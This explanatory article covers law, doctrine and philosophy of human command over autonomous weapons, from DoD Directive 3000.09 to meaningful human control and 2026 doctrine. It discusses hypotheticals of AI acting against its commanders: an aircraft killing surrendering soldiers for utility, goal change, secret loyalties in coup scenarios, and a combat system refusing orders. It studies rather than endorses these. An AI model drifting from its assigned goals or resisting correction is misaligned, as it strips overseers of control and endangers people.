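# Human command over autonomous military systems, and whether it holds if a system's goals change

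## What does it mean for a person to command an autonomous system?

Human command over autonomous military systems is the law, doctrine and engineering through which people direct, and are accountable for, machines that can find and attack targets on their own. These machines include drones, munitions that circle an area until a target appears, and ships' defensive missiles and guns. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these systems, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

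Weapons of this kind predate the current interest in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article, says that Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, which arguably puts it within the Pentagon's definition. How autonomous newer weapons are is disputed, and part of the disagreement is plainly about words. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and strike targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, says that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on board a drone, though Russia has come closest. But a few pages later it refers to the "fully autonomous systems" that Russia is fielding in Ukraine.

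A commander who sends out any of these weapons assumes that it will keep pursuing the goals people gave it. This assumption seldom needs stating for simpler weapons. How much the commander's authority would matter if the assumption were false depends first on what that authority consists of.

### Command, control and delegation

US joint doctrine, which all the American armed services share, defines command as "the authority a military commander lawfully exercises over subordinates to assign missions", according to *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, a paper on the website of the Air Force's Air University. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, reproduce a nearly identical definition, which adds that the authority comes from rank or assignment. Command is therefore a legal relation between people. A ship's captain has it from the moment of taking over the ship, even while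 asleep. Responsibility comes with command, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) describes as both the authority and the responsibility to lead an organisation to accomplish a mission.

In Air Force doctrine, "control," like command, is an authority, and it lets a commander employ forces. Airmen may say that a radar aircraft "controls" the fighters it guides, but the doctrine calls that battle management. In arguments about autonomous weapons, "control" usually means the practical ability to see what a system is doing and to change or stop it. This is the sense that matters for a machine, and a person can hold command without that ability.

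Drone warfare in Ukraine shows how easily a commander can lose control of a weapon while keeping command. CSIS describes a typical strike mission, on either side, as the work of three to six people for a single drone: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming cuts the radio link halfway to the target, most drones crash or drift off course. The crew has then lost control, because the pilot can no longer steer and the commander can no longer call off the attack. But the commander still has command, because he or she can still give orders to everyone in the crew and is still responsible for wherever the drone comes down.

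Better software can let a drone continue its attack after it loses the link to its operator, but it does not restore control, so nobody can recall the drone. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its flight path after losing the signal, pick out and prioritise targets with its own computer vision, and detonate on impact.

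Commanders cannot do everything themselves, so they delegate part of their authority to subordinates. *Manner of Addressing Officers*, a US Navy training text, states that an officer who delegates authority remains responsible and must make sure that the subordinate exercises it properly. In Air Force doctrine, a subordinate may adapt assigned tasks to fit the superior's intent, while the superior keeps the power to change the mission's purpose. The doctrine also warns that a subordinate with too little authority may overstep it to get the job done, and that one with more than the mission needs may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

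All of this assumes that the subordinate is human. A wing commander who receives delegated authority can ask what an order means, object to it, and face a court martial for abusing that authority. Software can take over the task and much of the judgement, but it cannot share the blame, so all of the responsibility stays with the people above it in the chain of command. The AI principles that the U.S. Department of Defense adopted in 2020 accordingly hold its personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

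### Four ways to divide the work

An imaginary, much simplified patrol ship has a combat system that can detect incoming threats, rank them by danger and fire interceptors at them. A captain commands the ship, and an operator sits at the combat system's console. Four contacts appear on the radar: a missile, two drones, and something that might be a civilian aircraft. The captain can set the combat system in any of four ways.

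In an **advisory-only system**, the machine ranks the ship's four contacts and recommends which to shoot first, and the crew decide, aim and fire. Under an **approval arrangement**, the machine does everything up to the shot, including the aiming, then waits for the operator's consent. Under a **veto arrangement**, it fires at the contacts in order unless the operator stops it. Under an **advisory-only human role**, the operator can type in a warning that the fourth contact looks like an airliner, and the machine may take it into account, but the machine decides.

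The two "advisory" names are easy to confuse. In an advisory-only system, the machine advises and people decide. An advisory-only human role reverses this, so the machine decides with advice from people.

| Setting | If the operator does nothing | If the operator objects | Usual term | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only system | No shot | No shot | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, if part of a weapon |
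| Approval | No shot | No shot | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | The system fires | The system stops, if the objection comes in time | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Advisory-only human role | The system fires | The system may fire anyway | Out of the loop | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

The biggest step in the table is from approval to veto, because it reverses what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. If smoke drives the operator from the console, the ship stops defending itself under approval but keeps firing under veto, including at the possible airliner.

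A captain can change the setting during a voyage. The patrol ship might normally operate under approval and switch to veto only while missiles are in the air. Air Force doctrine describes a similar arrangement among people, called conditions-based authorities, which a commander grants in an approved plan, often for a limited time.

### The American categories

The American categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track objects, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire and home in on them by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its design lets operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon with a person "on the loop" in this way still counts as autonomous, however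 closely that person is watching.

An article in Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is rough partly because an operator can consent to many attacks at once by selecting a group. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a particular model of tank. In the article's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for the tanks one by one, the operator's original choice has to cover a series of decisions that the operator never saw, and the directive does not settle whether the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

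Software that only gives advice fits even less well. The directive lists cueing targets to an operator among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, but it covers only weapon systems, and a targeting program that runs in a headquarters and fires nothing may not be one. CSIS wants to widen the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. Read strictly, that would still exclude a program that only recommends targets. The paper also claims, not quite consistently, that the change would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include such a program.

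The same machine can also move between categories depending on how its users choose to run it, with no change to its hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, makes two drones called the Altius 600 and 700. Linked through the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate a hunt as a swarm. Just Security suggests that they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons because of this ability. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", someone who supervises and can intervene, which would make it operator-supervised. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, when an Altius finds a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. Run that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon under an approval arrangement.

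The directive's wording leaves room for this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can choose targets, but whose owners intend never to use it that way, seems to meet both definitions. Just Security resolves the overlap by asking whether the weapon is both able and authorised to select targets, which is a sensible reading. On that reading, describing the patrol ship as semi-autonomous tells us only what its captain currently permits, since the ship could still fire without consent if one setting were changed.

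Disputes over the facts can be as hard to settle as disputes over the definition. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there because it reportedly attacked without a data link to any operator. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs the whole of a precision strike.

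### Meaningful human control

A person can take part in a military decision without controlling it. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*, a report on an understanding between Washington and Beijing that people should take part in military decisions involving AI, describes the usual worry. A system gathers the information, proposes the target and chooses the time of the attack before an officer is asked to approve it. If the officer has neither the time nor any independent information to check the recommendation, the approval is a formality.

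In 2013 Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, called on states to ensure "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase soon became common in diplomacy, but it has never had an agreed definition. According to Just Security, it is as ambiguous as the Pentagon's preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats defended that phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, arguing that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

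*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the most influential attempt to define the idea. It proposes two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The patrol ship's captain has reasons to protect the crew and to spare civilians. If the fourth contact begins to behave like an airliner, a system that tracks those reasons will drop it from the list of targets. A system that ranks contacts only by speed and distance will keep it on the list. That system fails the condition unless the operator reliably catches the mistake, because the condition applies to the crew and the machine together. Goal change, meaning any shift that leaves a system pursuing an objective other than the one its commanders set or believe it has,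 is a failure of tracking.

Deciding whose reasons count is harder, but it has to come before any test of tracking. The captain, the admiral who wrote the rules of engagement and the engineers who built the ranking software may all want slightly different things, and a system that responds perfectly to one could fail another.

The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what its effects are likely to be. It must also be right for others to hold that same person responsible for the result. Suppose that the patrol ship's captain had a half-day briefing on the combat system, while the contractor's engineer understands the ranking software thoroughly but does not know where the ship will sail or what traffic it will meet. Neither meets the condition. Being in command is not enough for the captain to meet it, because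 she answers for the ship from the day she takes it over, whether or not she knows how the combat system ranks its targets.

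## Why do militaries keep crews and operators in command?

Armed forces, lawyers and philosophers give several reasons for keeping people in command of machines that could do more on their own. Some of these reasons require only that a person be accountable for the weapon, as the patrol ship's captain is. Others require someone to approve each attack, and a few require a crew on board.

### Someone has to answer for the dead

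In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that holding commanders responsible for their weapons becomes unfair as the weapons become more autonomous. He imagines an aircraft, run by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

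Sparrow argues that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because even an enemy is owed that much respect. He also argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what this aircraft did. If both claims are true, deploying the aircraft is wrong.

He defends the claim about fairness by considering each party who might be blamed. If the designers warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it will make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

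Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Holding the machine responsible instead would mean punishing it, which requires that it can suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would risk a life that matters as much as the soldier's. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that no adult fully controls them and too immature to be blamed.

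*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that the officers and politicians who send out a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does, and that the comparison with child soldiers supports this conclusion. Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent.

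Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths could be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses in rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody has done wrong, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that people needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller apply the same idea, which they call a tolerance level, to weapons. Public authorities decide how reliably a weapon must avoid non-combatants, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it within set limits. Anyone who falls short is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, a weapon that attacks, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants may kill innocent people without anyone being to blame.

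They would permit this if the weapon exposes the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Similarly, a new dam creates a risk that it will burst, but the villagers below are better off if that risk is smaller than the risk from the floods the dam prevents.

Whether a weapon meets the first condition depends on an average, which testers can estimate only if the weapon behaves in war as it did in trials. Simpson and Müller also tentatively suggest that their reasoning about blameless malfunctions applies to systems whose goals the programmers have fixed, but not once a system can choose its own goals. A change in goals would therefore be a problem for their argument even if every engineer had met the standard, because the trials would have tested the weapon as it was before the change.

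*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. Himmelreich counts a commander as controlling an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur in any of them without the order. Suppose the patrol ship's captain switches to a veto arrangement and sails into a crowded strait. She controls whether there is any risk of the combat system firing, because it would not fire without her order. Her control doesn't extend to which drone it fires at, since small differences in the traffic would change the target.

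Himmelreich thinks control over a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the outcome. In one of his examples, a killer starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. He doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In another, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander may have done nothing blameworthy but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

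His argument deliberately covers only control. Responsibility also seems to require knowledge, and the captain's position is weaker there. If the contractor told her that the system would spare airliners, and its goals have since changed, she was running a different risk from the one she chose.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already settles who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Consent would partly answer Sparrow's complaint that the officer is blamed unfairly. But a person who can neither foresee nor prevent the machines' acts would be accepting liability for them more than commanding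 them.

Machines might also make blame easier to assign. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while software can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. The paper identifies unpredictability as the real ethical problem. That seems right, and records do little to reduce unpredictability because investigators read them after people have died.

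The replies to Sparrow show that somebody can usually answer for an autonomous weapon. Sparrow himself later made part of the ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting, at least in some settings, in *Robots and respect* (2016). The debate supports having a commander who understands the weapon and decides whether to send it out, but neither Simpson and Müller's argument nor Himmelreich's requires an operator who approves each shot.

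### Judgement when the plan runs out

The case for having a person approve each shot depends more on judgement. War keeps producing situations that designers did not foresee. In some of them, a person may notice that the machine's picture of events makes no sense when the machine cannot detect the error. So, the argument goes, a person should check that picture before the machine uses force.

The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later told interviewers that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radar had picked up nothing.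 Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. His system was in effect advisory-only, and his doubt mattered because the people above him would have had only minutes to decide. He admitted that he had not been sure and put the odds of a real attack at about even. Another officer might have reported an attack, and a program that waited for radar to confirm the launches might have held back too. The episode shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake. It is poor evidence of how often people will, because an officer who overrules a correct warning, or passes on a false one that someone else catches, is much less likely to become famous.

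People also make mistakes that a machine might avoid. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, attributes this partly to the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because a robot doesn't need to protect itself and so can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can also be built without fear or anger, and it can combine information from more sensors, faster, than a person can.

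Arkin claims only that machines would behave better than soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops serving in Iraq, in which about 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

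All of these figures describe people. When Arkin compared people with machines, he was predicting how the machines would behave, and his list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from civilians, turning the law into rules that a machine can apply in real time, and guaranteeing that its behaviour stays within them. One of the advantages he describes applies to any uncrewed vehicle, since a drone's remote operator can also hold fire without risking a crew on board. Arkin would probably answer that distance creates its own danger, since he writes of "numbed killing" by crews in Nevada who attack targets on the other side of the world.

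Arkin's claim about motives is less convincing. He lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, among them revenge, lust for power, profit and "utility", meaning that the killing helps to win, and he calls all of these forms of thinking alien to AI. Revenge may be alien to AI, but utility is less obviously so for a system that pursues an objective. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft may kill its prisoners for that reason, without any anger.

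Petrov's case and Arkin's argument are compatible. A machine could commit fewer ordinary wrongs than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier and still need a person to catch its error on the rare occasion when its sensors detect something new. This division of labour would work only if that person could tell those occasions from ordinary ones.

### Force has to serve a lawful government

A commander also connects a weapon to a government. This argument holds that force is legitimate only when lawful political authorities direct it, and that they direct it through orders somebody has to interpret, carry out and answer for. In the United States, these orders pass from the president through the secretary of defense to the senior commanders of forces in the field. If the government agrees to a ceasefire that begins at noon, the patrol ship's captain has to be able to stop her combat system from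 firing at noon, and to answer for it if she can't.

One objection is that machines should make political control easier, because human officers sometimes defy their governments. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his policy in the Korean War. A weapon with no career, public following or opinions about policy seems more likely to obey.

The objection is right about obedience, but that obedience creates a new difficulty. A general who wants an army to act against its government has to convince many officers that his orders are valid, or frighten them into obeying. To command software, he may need only the right access codes. An obedient machine serves the lawful government if someone or something reliably prevents everyone else from giving it orders.

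### Coups need many willing hands

Some writers value soldiers for their ability to disobey. A massacre or a coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell someone. A leader who expects refusals may not give the order. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines do the work of such officers, a leader no longer needs their consent.

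An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, calls such machines "AI henchmen". It cites a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the 2024 Supreme Court case *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, a Navy special operations unit, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune, the members of the unit would have a legal duty to refuse. The law professor Jack Goldsmith has described the threat of prosecuting subordinates as a powerful check on the executive branch. That threat would not deter a machine that does not fear punishment, and the machine may also do the job better than a person would.

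In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended the worry from single crimes to the seizure of a state. They describe how a head of state could replace officers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Insiders could also build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt, or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI good enough to plan and carry out a takeover. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet staged a coup in any of these ways.

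People often comply, which weakens the argument. In the survey that Arkin cites, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Reluctance to kill may be more common than willingness to report. Arkin repeats a claim by the army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned those numbers. Human reluctance is probably a better safeguard against a coup, where the plotters must rely on strangers, than against an atrocity by a single platoon whose members depend on one another to stay alive.

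### Machines that refuse, and what that costs a commander

Designers might be able to build machines that can refuse orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. The paper defines agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, so applying the proposal to a ship's guns goes somewhat beyond its subject. But AI agents working for the state are among its main concerns. It argues that unless these agents are designed to obey the law, they may be much more willing than people to follow unlawful orders.

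Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines a law-following system as one that refuses illegal orders and refuses to carry out legal orders by illegal means. An admiral could lawfully order such a system to clear a strait of enemy boats, but it would have to reject a plan that also sank the fishing fleet.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as "legal actorship", which would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. A court could then find that a machine had broken the law. But a legal duty would not by itself make the machine obey, which is also the problem with henchmen, so compliance would depend on whether developers succeed in building the duty into its behaviour.

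Suppose a patrol ship's combat system will not fire on civilian aircraft. A contact closes on the ship, and the captain receives an intelligence report that the enemy is flying an explosive-laden drone with an airliner's transponder signal. She orders the system to fire. The report came by voice and the system has no access to it, so it classifies the contact as an airliner and refuses. The refusal saves a planeload of passengers if the report is wrong, but the ship may be lost if the report is right.

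The same mechanism produces both the protection and the limit, so she can't have one without the other. Her navy could give her an override, but then anyone who obtained it, including a captain who means to commit a crime, would again have a system that carries out criminal orders. Requiring two officers to agree to the override would restore something like the check that people provide, but it would take time that the ship may not have.

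Human subordinates limit their commanders in the same way, and armies have adapted to it. A gunner who refuses an order can give her reasons, hear the intelligence report and change her mind. If she still refuses, a court martial can later decide whether she was right. When the machine does not fire, the captain may be unable to tell whether the cause is a legal objection, a broken sensor or a goal change.

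Engineers could in principle build a system that refuses unlawful attacks but always accepts being switched off. Its commander could not make it carry out an unlawful attack but could still stop it from attacking. Such a system would not be completely obedient, but it might still be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, new orders or shutdown without resisting or working around them. However, it would have to accept orders to change its own settings, and a commander might use such an order to remove the refusal. The designers would have to decide who, other than the commander, could change that part of the system.

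### Crews aboard and crews nearby

Some reasons for keeping people close to a weapon are more technical than ethical. Sparrow noted that the communications link between an uncrewed weapon and its overseer is an obvious weak point, because losing it could disable a whole force. He saw this as a reason to expect militaries to let the weapons act alone. Militaries can also respond by moving the overseer closer.

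In the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, a fighter pilot oversees uncrewed jets flying nearby. Anduril and General Atomics built the first two designs. The Air Force has justified the programme largely by cost, because it can afford more of these aircraft than additional fighters. It describes the pilot as a team leader who assigns tasks while software does most of the flying. Keeping the pilot nearby shortens the radio link, but it also puts the person the arrangement relies on within reach of enemy missiles. The pilot also has to think about several aircraft instead of one.

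Ships need people for different reasons. On a long voyage, the crew repairs failed pumps and leaking pipes and puts out fires. The U.S. Navy planned a Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, chiefly to carry missiles, that could sail with or without people aboard. Before the Navy could buy it in quantity, Congress wanted proof that the engines could run for 30 days without anyone maintaining them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went further with the Defiant, a prototype ship with no provision for a crew. Leaving out the crew saved space and weight, and the designers relied on spare capacity to keep the ship going when parts break.

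If the Defiant's approach works, ships will no longer need crews for repairs. Boarding other vessels is harder to do without people. An uncrewed ship can follow a suspected smuggler for weeks, but somebody still has to climb aboard, search the hold and question the master. A crew also deters some hostile acts. In August 2022 an Iranian ship in the Gulf took a small uncrewed American surveillance boat in tow, and released it after a U.S. Navy patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Seizing a boat with sailors aboard would have been much more serious.

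The US Air Force has described its B-21 bomber as designed to fly with or without a crew. General Robin Rand, who then led the command responsible for American bombers, said in 2016 that he wanted pilots aboard, particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. His reason did not depend on whether software could fly the route. Nuclear missions also have their own launch rules, and a cockpit can give the crew manual controls as a safeguard.

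### What reliable machines would change

If machines reliably did what their orders and design intended, nobody would need to sail with a ship to fix it, and fighter pilots would have less reason to fly near their drones. Arkin's case would be much stronger, and there would be much less need for another Petrov. But a military could never be certain that its machines were this reliable, because nobody can test a machine in a situation that nobody has thought of.

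Even if autonomous weapons were reliable, responsibility and political control would still be reasons to keep people in command. A reliable weapon would kill fewer people by mistake, but the families of those it did kill would still be entitled to know who had sent it and why. A government would also still have to make sure that the weapon served the government's own purpose, because a weapon can reliably serve someone else's.

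The argument about coups would get stronger if robot armies became reliable. A usurper could then count on one at the decisive moment, because it would carry out his orders as readily as the lawful government's unless its designers had also made it refuse unlawful orders.

The reasons that still hold all require people who choose the objective, can change it and are accountable for the result. Once a machine shoots more accurately than its operator, accuracy becomes a weak reason to require the operator's consent to every shot. That consent is still valuable where the operator might refuse a commander's order.

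## What do the rules require?

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require an operator to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that news reports have often suggested otherwise. The Pentagon set this policy in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Most of the directive covers the period before a weapon reaches a commander: who approves it, how engineers test it, and what its operators will be able to see and stop.

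### Judgement without a person in the loop

The Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has deliberately kept the meaning of "appropriate" flexible, and a US paper from August 2018 noted that the right level of judgement can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that the policy requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

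The patrol ship's captain could exercise that kind of judgement well before any shooting starts. She studies the expected air traffic, decides to enter the strait, and switches the combat system to a veto arrangement for two hours. Even if the operator never intervenes, a person has decided where, when and why the ship may use force.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. In practice, the officials who approve a weapon have to decide, and they work for the department that wants to use it. Human Rights Watch also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the new wording followed the department's style guide and was not intended to change the meaning.

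The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its exclusions include mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities. It therefore does not cover software that breaks into an enemy's air-defence network on its own, even if the break-in is meant to let bombers through.

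### Three approvals, and the weapons that don't need them

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve it again before the armed forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

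The first review examines the design. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, the developers need test results, a completed legal review and adequate training for the operators. They also need a way to monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

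Several kinds of weapon are exempt from both reviews, though they still go through the ordinary process for buying weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if nobody intends to run them autonomously. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects rather than people as targets. Similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

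The patrol ship could therefore shoot down missiles and drones under a veto arrangement without any of the senior officials reviewing its combat system. It could also do so with nobody aboard, as long as an operator elsewhere supervised it and could stop it. The navy would need the senior officials' approval if it wanted the system to hunt enemy boats along a coast or to keep firing after the operator objected. The directive would let them approve even a system that the crew can only warn, not stop, if they thought the captain's decision to switch it on involved enough human judgement.

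The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Software doesn't enforce those intended uses, so the Department of Defense makes regional commanders responsible for keeping exempt weapons within them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Congress has not forbidden such waivers, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require notice of changes to the directive within 30 days and, until 2029, an annual report on the autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. Both go to the congressional defence committees, so the public may learn of them much later or never.

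### What testing has to show

The testing requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and they must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data.

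Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, testers check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, or conditions the system can be in. Suppose a contractor updates the patrol ship's software so that it can coordinate its fire with a second ship. Waiting for the other ship's data would be a new operating state, and testers would have to find out what the system does if that data never arrives. The Congressional Research Service reads these provisions as covering changes made by machine learning as well as those made by engineers. An approved weapon may also need a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, targets or environment change substantially.

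The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not commit the Pentagon to the lowest possible risk. It explicitly rejects eliminating risk by never firing. This standard is close to Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, but they also attached conditions, such as exposing civilians to less risk than human soldiers would. The directive contains no numerical limit or comparison of that kind.

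Operators' displays must show the system's status and make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

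### A new doctrine and a presidential order

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy that told the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" terms to its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Under these terms, a company that supplies an AI model cannot forbid a use that the law allows. The strategy did not change Directive 3000.09, but it made the directive more important, because suppliers could no longer add their own restrictions to the government's.

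In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the American armed forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the revision, which Bloomberg first reported in June. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of war and enemies' use of AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

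Human monitoring may not give an operator a veto. An operator who watches a machine initiate an attack can stop it only with a working means of doing so and enough time to use it, and the term "human monitoring" does not imply either.

Under the same doctrine, forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-supported decisions but does not supply them. Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the chapter can both be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible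 future. But the department could change its practice without violating the directive, which has never required a person in the loop.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to watch what a system does and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives people give it.

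The patrol ship's combat system is controllable if the crew can see that it is tracking an airliner and stop it. It is steerable if engineers can make it defend the ship without endangering civilian traffic. If the system were controllable but not steerable, the crew would spend the voyage correcting it as it kept choosing the wrong targets. The crew of a ship with a steerable but uncontrollable system would depend on the engineers having got the objectives right before it sailed.

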